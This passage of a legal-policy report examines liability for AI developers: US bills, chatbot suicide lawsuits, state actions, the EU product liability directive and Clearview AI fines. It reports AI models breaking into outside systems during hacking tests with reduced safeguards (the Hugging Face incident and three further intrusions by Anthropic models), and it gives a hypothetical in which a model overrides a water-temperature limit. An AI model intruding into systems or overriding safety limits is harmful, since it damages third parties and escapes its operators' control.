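The outcome is less clear for a state statute that created a new kind of liability for AI developers, because such a statute is neither common law nor a law of general application. If it made developers pay for harm after a model's release, a court would probably treat it as a law about deployment and uphold it. If it penalised careless training, as parts of SB 1047 did, the court would probably strike it down. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes of this kind because many state laws do not separate development from deployment.

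The draft also has a safe harbour for the licensed private verifiers that large developers would have to hire to check their safety plans. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The safe harbour would leave the developer's own liability in place, which makes it better for victims than SB 813. But if the developer could not pay, the victim would have no claim against a verifier that had carelessly approved the model, though the verifier might lose its licence.

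The House Democrats' own AI commission quickly refused to support the draft (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) found opposition among industry, civil society and labour groups.

In September 2026, US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable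 steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

This bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, and it is unclear from the reports whether tort claims would survive. American tort law is mostly state law, so a loosely worded override could reach it. A federal duty of care would not make up for the loss if only the government could enforce it, because victims would then depend on the administration in office to act. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but expected it to face difficulties.

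A third proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, also seeks to pre-empt state AI frameworks. Blackburn released it in March 2026 as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

### Proposals to widen liability

Other legislators want to make developers easier to sue, and the Trump administration has unexpectedly given them some encouragement. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. This position is hard to reconcile with a pre-emption law that weakens tort claims. It also assumes that existing law is adequate, which legal experts doubt. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland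 that the law has not settled whether developers must keep their models from helping to cause harm, or whether the users who instruct the models share the blame.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have tried to settle part of this question with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

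Hawley promoted the bill at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were wary. Joni Ernst wanted to avoid falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That worry is a stronger objection to rules on how American companies develop models than to liability for hacking American computers, because such liability could in principle apply to a Chinese developer too. Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill by the next day, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

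The law professor Paul Ohm told the same hearing that state tort law was flexible enough to cover AI agents, but that criminal law was less suitable because many offences require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which goes well beyond what Hawley and Murphy propose.

A week later, on 7 October 2026, Trahan released a draft of her own, the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make suing AI developers easier for third parties, such as the factory's owner. Trahan's earlier draft with Obernolte would only have preserved third parties' existing claims.

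Legislators in Rhode Island and New Jersey have proposed strict liability. The Rhode Island bill, which did not pass in 2025, would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the system. A developer might well respond to such a law by no longer offering its models in Rhode Island, because it would lose far fewer customers than by withdrawing from California. It would have little reason to move its laboratories, since moving would not affect claims over injuries in Rhode Island.

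## American lawsuits against AI developers

Most frontier developers have their headquarters and much of their property in the United States. Anyone who sues them there should be able to find a court with jurisdiction and collect damages if they win, so American lawsuits show how well liability works when the developer has not moved abroad. The best-known injury claims so far come from the families of chatbot users who died by suicide. A cyberattack in July 2026 raised a different problem, because the victim was a company whose losses were mainly financial.

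### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk with AI characters. He became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. Later that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two men had worked on an earlier chatbot.

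Garcia claimed that the app was defective and that the defendants had been negligent and had deceived users. She alleged, among other faults, that the app did not check users' ages and that many of its characters claimed to be real people.

In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, according to documents listed in Garcia's Senate testimony (2025). The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. They also said that the app was a service rather than a product, and that they had no duty to prevent a suicide.

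In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove.

American courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so Conway allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned design choices, such as the missing age checks, and not ideas or expressions within the app. This distinction would help the owner of the wrecked factory, who is complaining about damaged machines rather than anything the agent wrote. But the ruling is one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and other courts do not have to follow it.

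Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. If a higher court disagreed with Conway, many claims over harmful conversations could fail. Claims over hacking would be safer, because the First Amendment does not protect breaking into a computer.

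The judge also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

Google's presence in the case mattered because Character Technologies alone might have been unable to pay an award. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired its founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left only a shell of a company. Conway let her pursue claims that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

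Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave a Florida court no jurisdiction over the founders. She argued instead that they had controlled the company so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one, and Judge Conway gave her time to gather evidence for this.

The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

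### Raine v. OpenAI and the other private claims

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025, his family sued OpenAI in California state court in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family argued in its complaint that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If the family can prove this, it would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

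Other families filed similar suits, and on 30 January 2026 a judge ordered the courts to handle them together in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the group. On 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

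Some plaintiffs live abroad, including the father of a 15-year-old boy from Lebanon. Canadian families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Michigan Public (2026). The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and should have told the authorities.

By suing in California, these families avoid having to enforce a foreign judgment there. OpenAI could ask the court to leave a case to the courts of the country where the harm happened, which American judges can do if they find those courts much more suitable. The plaintiffs would then again face the problem of collecting from a company abroad.

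The Canadian cases and a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams also involve victims who were not using the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's son killed her after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions about her. In a similar case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts will have to decide how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users. All of these victims suffered physical harm, so their cases will not settle who can recover for financial loss.

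### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general have brought separate cases on behalf of the public, mainly under consumer-protection and privacy laws. A state generally has to show that a company misled consumers or mishandled their data, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state that wins can usually obtain fines and an order to change the product. Families who want compensation for a death still have to bring their own claims.

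Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot when it sued Character Technologies in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June and is trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in its own courts.

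Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states also object to how OpenAI collected children's data. Iowa added a claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

Moving its headquarters out of California would not help OpenAI much in these cases, because each state is suing over the company's statements and sales to its own residents. OpenAI must also defend itself in nine state courts at once. But elected officials can drop these cases or settle them for little money, which they cannot do with a family's own claim.

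### Changes to the products

Both companies changed their products around the time of the lawsuits. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

The timing suggests that the suits had some influence, and the strongest example is OpenAI's post on the day of the Raine complaint. But the companies faced other pressure in the same months. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, the Senate held a hearing where bereaved parents testified, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. Character Technologies cited regulators' questions and news reports when it announced its ban. Bloomberg Law also found that companies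 were changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations.

Character.AI's age rating changed from 12 and over in August 2024, before Garcia sued, so that change probably had little to do with a lawsuit. It is reasonable to say that the suits added to the pressure on both companies, but nobody has shown that either would have left its product unchanged without them.

### A $1.5 billion settlement

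A copyright case has shown how much money plaintiffs can collect from a frontier developer, which the chatbot cases have not yet done. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Anthropic could afford the settlement, having raised $13 billion from investors a few days earlier.

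Unlike accident victims, the authors could seek statutory damages, which American copyright law lets a court award without proof of loss. These are $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, the total could have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle, even though it might have argued that each author had lost only the price of a book.

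The case was also easy to bring as a class action. The authors could use Anthropic's own files to show which books it had copied, and the same facts applied to every member of the class. In an accident case, by contrast, each victim has to prove their loss and that the developer's carelessness caused it. The settlement shows that an American court can pressure a frontier developer into paying a very large sum, but it is weak evidence of how often an injured person would win or how much they would receive.

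### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had not taken part in the test or signed any contract covering it, so it is in much the same position as the factory's owner.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. Until then, Hugging Face had nobody to sue. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace login credentials and hire outside investigators. Those costs would be the core of its claim. Customers might also have claims if the intruders had taken their data, although Hugging Face at first confirmed access only to some internal datasets and credentials.

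Jurisdiction would be easy to establish. Hugging Face could sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and much of its property. Hugging Face is based in New York and might also be able to sue there if it could show that the harm occurred in that state. A foreign customer could also sue in California, or try the courts of its own country if it suffered direct damage there.

Finding a legal theory that fits is harder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Hawley and Murphy want to amend, already lets victims sue for damage or loss, including the cost of responding to an intrusion, so financial loss would not be an obstacle. But the act generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out.

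*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests using a provision on reckless damage, because OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But the provision still requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. The paper cites two precedents, one in which a person released a self-replicating program and the other in which a carmaker sent out a software update. OpenAI started a test but did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The act also bars claims for negligently designed software, which would give OpenAI another defence. No court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

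Negligence fits OpenAI's conduct better. Hugging Face could argue that a careful developer would not have tested such capable models with reduced safeguards unless it had contained them properly. But the duty of care rarely covers purely financial loss, because courts worry that one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not damaged their property.

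Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses. It was the direct victim of the intrusion, and compensating it would not invite claims from everyone who suffered an indirect loss. It could also argue that the intruders had damaged its property by compromising its machines and data, though courts disagree on whether damage to data counts as property damage. The same problem arises in the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that "property" in the act's definition of a serious incident seems to mean physical objects, so on a narrow reading OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in.

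In the factory example, this rule would treat two very similar accidents differently. If the worm wrecks the machines, the owner has an ordinary claim for property damage and can usually also recover the profits lost while they are out of action. If the worm only locks the factory's computers for a week, the owner might recover nothing in negligence.

Product liability is less promising. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved, so it had not sold or distributed the product that caused the harm. Another possible theory is strict liability for dangerous activities. In an interview with Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, compares AI to a tiger whose owner must pay if it escapes and bites someone. Lior admits that this approach is not currently popular. Traditionally, the rule covers injury and property damage rather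 than purely financial loss.

Hugging Face has not tested any of these theories. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026), and the companies have not announced a settlement since. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. If the purchase closes, Nvidia would control any claim and might not want to sue OpenAI, a major customer for its chips.

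A lawsuit against OpenAI over the incident asks for a court order to prevent another attack (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A coalition of attorneys general has also written to OpenAI to demand information, arguing that the company may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Either the lawsuit or the letter could lead to safer testing, but the court order would not repay Hugging Face's costs.

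### Expanding negligence, and the risk of silence

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that would help a victim like Hugging Face. The first would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model acts much like a human committing a serious wrong. A person who broke into Hugging Face's systems would have committed a crime, so OpenAI's duty would cover Hugging Face's cost of responding to the break-in, even if the intrusion had damaged no property.

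The second is a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product liability. A driver whose new car suddenly loses its brakes can sometimes take the manufacturer to trial without identifying the faulty part, because brakes do not normally fail like that. Under Ramakrishnan's version, a victim could take a developer to trial without further proof of carelessness if the developer's model had done something resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or had clearly fallen short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

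This rule would remove a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, who can rarely find out how a developer trained and tested its model. But juries might assume carelessness whenever a model did something shocking, which would bring the rule close to strict liability in practice. Judges would also have to decide when a model's behaviour is close enough to human wrongdoing for the rule to apply. Hacking is an easy case, but bad financial advice could be an honest mistake or close to fraud.

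Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and disclosing what they find. By not looking for dangerous behaviour, a developer may avoid creating evidence for a future plaintiff and having to explain why it ignored a warning. Because the public depends heavily on developers to discover these risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation that lets government or neutral experts check developers' work.

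Victims can depend on developers' disclosures to learn that they have been harmed. In July 2026, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Two of them had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Without Anthropic's review, those two might never have known that they had a claim.

The threat of liability did not stop either company from coming forward. It may encourage some record-keeping, since Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document every decision to reduce safeguards, as a defence against accusations of recklessness. But that incentive does not necessarily extend to searching for incidents that nobody else has noticed. OpenAI also failed to report at least one other incident, in May 2026, to the European regulator. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about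 the reporting rules may be part of the reason.

The institute recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by not looking for incidents. The evidence could help victims anywhere, but California would struggle to enforce these requirements against a developer that did its testing in another country.

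## The European Union's new product liability rules

American courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the maker took every care. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can often also claim from a company inside it. This could help victims of developers that have no presence in Europe, but legislators designed the rule mainly for imported goods, and it is poorly suited to online models.

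### When the rules take effect

EU governments must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The original text covered products that go on the market after that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to after 8 December. Older products, including models already on sale, stay under a 1985 directive unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products. Developers replace their main models often, so the new rules should soon cover most of the models in use.

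Many governments are running late in writing the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. France had a working group but no published draft. Houlié, a member of the French parliament, had asked the justice minister for a date months earlier in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*.

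The delay matters because a directive cannot impose duties directly on a private company. Until France passes a law, its courts must apply the existing articles of the Civil Code, interpreting them in line with the new rules as far as the wording allows. In a report to the Paris bar, Kowalski (2026) traces those articles to the 1985 directive. A developer may therefore avoid some of the new liability because the government missed its deadline. A victim who loses compensation as a result may be able to claim from the French state.

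### What counts as a defect

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. But the "mere source code" of software is not a product, and neither is information, which leaves some doubt about whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is no different. The victim would reply that the software producing the advice was defective. Garcia's successful arguments in Florida similarly concerned the design of an app rather than the ideas in it.

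A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, including when people misuse the product in foreseeable ways. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. The court must also consider the product's ability to learn after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

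Developers can avoid liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under their control. They will probably use this defence often for AI, since researchers still cannot fully explain how models behave. But the defence fails if science could have revealed the defect, even if the developer never looked for it. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances. Finland plans to keep its long-standing exclusion, while Germany will generally allow the defence, according to Reed Smith.

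Manufacturers are not normally liable for defects that arise after a product goes on the market. Software is different because its maker can keep changing it. A developer remains liable for later defects caused by its updates, or by a lack of necessary safety updates, while the product is within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers could be liable for later defects for as long as it offers the model. Victims generally have ten years from the product's release to start a claim, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial change to the product starts a new period.

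### How the rules help claimants prove a case

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

This presumption is especially useful against a developer abroad, because a European court can apply it without help from the developer's home country. For claims that the directive covers, a developer that moved abroad would therefore gain much less by withholding its records.

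The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The malfunction presumption resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. A missing log can count against a developer if the law required the product to keep one, which makes it riskier to avoid collecting evidence.

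If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. When a case remains too complex to prove even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Which victims and losses count

Only individuals can claim for their losses under the directive, so a company cannot claim if an AI agent damages its machines. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that is not used professionally, and damage to property unless the owner uses it only for work.

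The factory's owner in the earlier example would therefore still have to prove negligence or find another claim under German law. Hugging Face would be in the same position if OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in Europe. But if the worm had made a machine crush a worker's hand, the worker could claim under the directive even if they had never used the AI agent.

The rules do not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. The same article reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

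A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, and national law cannot cap the amount. But the directive does not require anyone to carry insurance, so it does little about developers that lack the money to pay the damages they owe.

### Who is liable when the maker is abroad

A manufacturer outside the EU is liable in the same way as one inside it. A French court would normally apply French law to an injury in France, wherever the manufacturer is based. The directive also makes other companies liable, in a set order, to give victims a defendant they can reach more easily.

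| Who may be liable | When | How well the role fits an online model |
|---|---|---|
| Importer: whoever puts a foreign product on the EU market | Alongside the manufacturer | Well, if a European subsidiary or reseller supplies the model |
| Authorised representative: someone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer | Alongside the manufacturer | Probably well, if the developer has appointed one |
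| Fulfilment service provider: a company that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching a product | If there is no importer or representative in the EU | Badly, because these are services for physical goods |
| Distributor: any other supplier of the product | If the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails within a month to name one or the distributor that supplied it | Possibly, for a company that resells access |
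| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | As for a distributor, but only if the platform appears to be supplying the product itself or controlling the seller | Possibly, for an app store |

The first difficulty is that there may be no separate importer for a victim to sue. If an American developer sells subscriptions to French users from its own website, no other company brings the model into the EU, so the developer is arguably its own importer. An Irish subsidiary that supplied European customers would find it much harder to deny that it was the importer.

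The authorised representative is more promising. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and that representative seems to meet the directive's definition too. The representative could then have to pay for injuries caused by the developer's model, so it has good reason to ask the developer for insurance or a guarantee. But a representative might be a small company with little money. The AI Act also exempts most open-source models from this requirement, and a developer might ignore it.

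A lawyer might argue that a cloud company is a fulfilment provider because it stores software and sends it to users, but this argument is weak because the definition refers to warehousing and packaging. Websites that host free models are also hard to classify under the rules. A visitor who downloads a model may not be buying anything from a trader, and the site may make clear that someone else made the model.

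No court has ruled on any of this, because the rules have not yet taken effect. If none of the roles applies, the victim can sue only the developer, and may be unable to collect a judgment if the developer has no property in Europe.

### One injury, two models

Suppose a French company sells an app that uses AI to control home heating. The AI model overrides the limit on the water temperature, and the water badly scalds a customer in France. This example assumes that France has put the directive into its law.

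In the first version, the French company built its app on an American company's model and pays for each use. The French company is liable as the app's manufacturer, including for any defective component it built into the app. The American company is liable as a component manufacturer if a defect in its model made the app defective. The customer can claim the full amount from either company.

The American company could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the app's design, for example if the French company had let a general-purpose model set the temperature without any fixed limit. The American company could not use its contract with the French company against the customer, though the contract could still affect how the two companies share the cost. If the French company went bankrupt, the customer could claim from the American company, or from its importer or representative in the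 EU.

In the second version, the French company downloaded a Chinese developer's model for free and runs it on its own servers. The French company is liable as before. The Chinese developer may owe nothing, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Whether the exemption applies depends on the model and on why the developer released it. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and that anyone can use, change and pass on. A model released only as weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not meet that description, especially if its licence forbids some uses. A commercial purpose could also rule out the exemption. Putting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, but supplying a free product can be, for example as part of a sponsoring campaign. A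 company that gives away one model to attract customers to its paid service may or may not qualify. A university or non-profit would have a much better claim to the exemption.

If the exemption does apply, the customer can claim only from the French company. If that company is bankrupt, the customer may get nothing. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

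If it does not apply, the Chinese developer is liable as a component manufacturer, just like the American one, but it may have no representative or property in the EU. The Chinese developer would also have another defence if the French company had retrained the model and introduced the defect. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer.

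The free model is therefore riskier for the French company, which may have to pay the whole cost of an injury. The company has reason to test the model carefully and buy insurance, but the Chinese developer has much less reason to make the model safer. The problem is worse if the injured person downloaded the model directly, because there is no French company to sue. A developer can thus avoid much of its liability in Europe by giving its model away, though it loses the income from selling it.

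### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It was meant to help people bring claims under national law for harm caused by someone's fault. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, describes its two main parts. The first would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume carelessness if a company refused. The second would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output if the company had broken certain safety duties.

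These rules would have covered financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy, which the product liability directive leaves out. They could also have helped businesses, including the factory's owner. But they would not have created a new claim for damages, so the owner would still have needed one under German law. A general-purpose agent also would not automatically have counted as high-risk.

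The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The Commission said it did so because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

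France argued that existing national law was enough and that the proposal might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had doubts, and even supporters such as the Netherlands found it too complicated. The withdrawal came as the US vice president, JD Vance, was attacking AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but European officials denied giving in to American pressure.

Nannini argues that the withdrawal made the law more complicated, because companies now face 27 national systems for claims outside the product liability directive. A large American company can afford lawyers in every country, while a European start-up may not be able to. This is reasonable, although the proposal would only have set a minimum and left countries free to adopt rules more favourable to claimants. Nannini also cites a finding that the EU's data protection law cut companies' profits by 8.1 per cent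 on average. That law is a single regulation for the whole EU, so the figure is weak evidence of the cost of having 27 different ones.

Nannini also suggests that foreign companies could enter Europe through the country with the most favourable liability law, but the place-of-harm rule would limit the benefit of doing so.

Some members of the European Parliament want to bring the proposal back. In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. This would address a gap in the product liability directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer whose unreleased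 model escaped during a test could use that defence.

### The British and American approaches

Britain is relying on its existing law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concludes that contract and negligence law can already deal with most harm from AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

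Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and probably does not cover software on its own. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a smart fridge with AI inside could be a product, while a separate AI system probably could not. Someone scalded because of the heating app in Manchester would probably have to prove that a company had been careless. The developer of the underlying model would be hard to sue, since the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. Someone with the same injury in France would not have to prove carelessness or foreseeability, though the developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

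Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would bring the American definition of a product closer to Europe's, but it would give victims less help against foreign developers. Those developers would have to appoint an agent, which would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but the agent would not have to pay if the developer lost. In Europe, a victim can claim damages from the authorised representative. The American bill would do more to keep out developers that refuse to appoint anyone, because a court could order them to stop offering their systems.

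## Clearview AI in Europe and the United States

No court has yet applied the product liability directive to a company that stays out of Europe, but privacy regulators have spent years trying to control one, Clearview AI. The New York company runs a search engine for faces. According to the American court opinion in FindLaw's *In re*, it copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion. Clearview once sold searches to private businesses, but its customers are now American federal and state agencies and their contractors.

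Clearview is far smaller than a frontier developer, and it harms people's privacy rather than their property. But it did the same thing to Europeans and Americans, so its case allows a comparison of how each place responded. Regulators pursued it in Europe, while private claimants pursued it in the United States.

### Fines from five countries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. Britain kept almost the same law when it left the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, five national authorities fined Clearview under these laws.

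The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national authorities, republished Italy's notice as *Facial recognition* (2022), Greece's as *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022), and France's as *Facial recognition* (2023). Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives its own figure in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Dutch figure comes from the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024).

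| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Orders to Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting images of people in Italy, erase their data and appoint a representative in the EU |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5m | Stop collecting British residents' data and delete it |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20m | Stop collecting biometric data on people in Greece and delete it |
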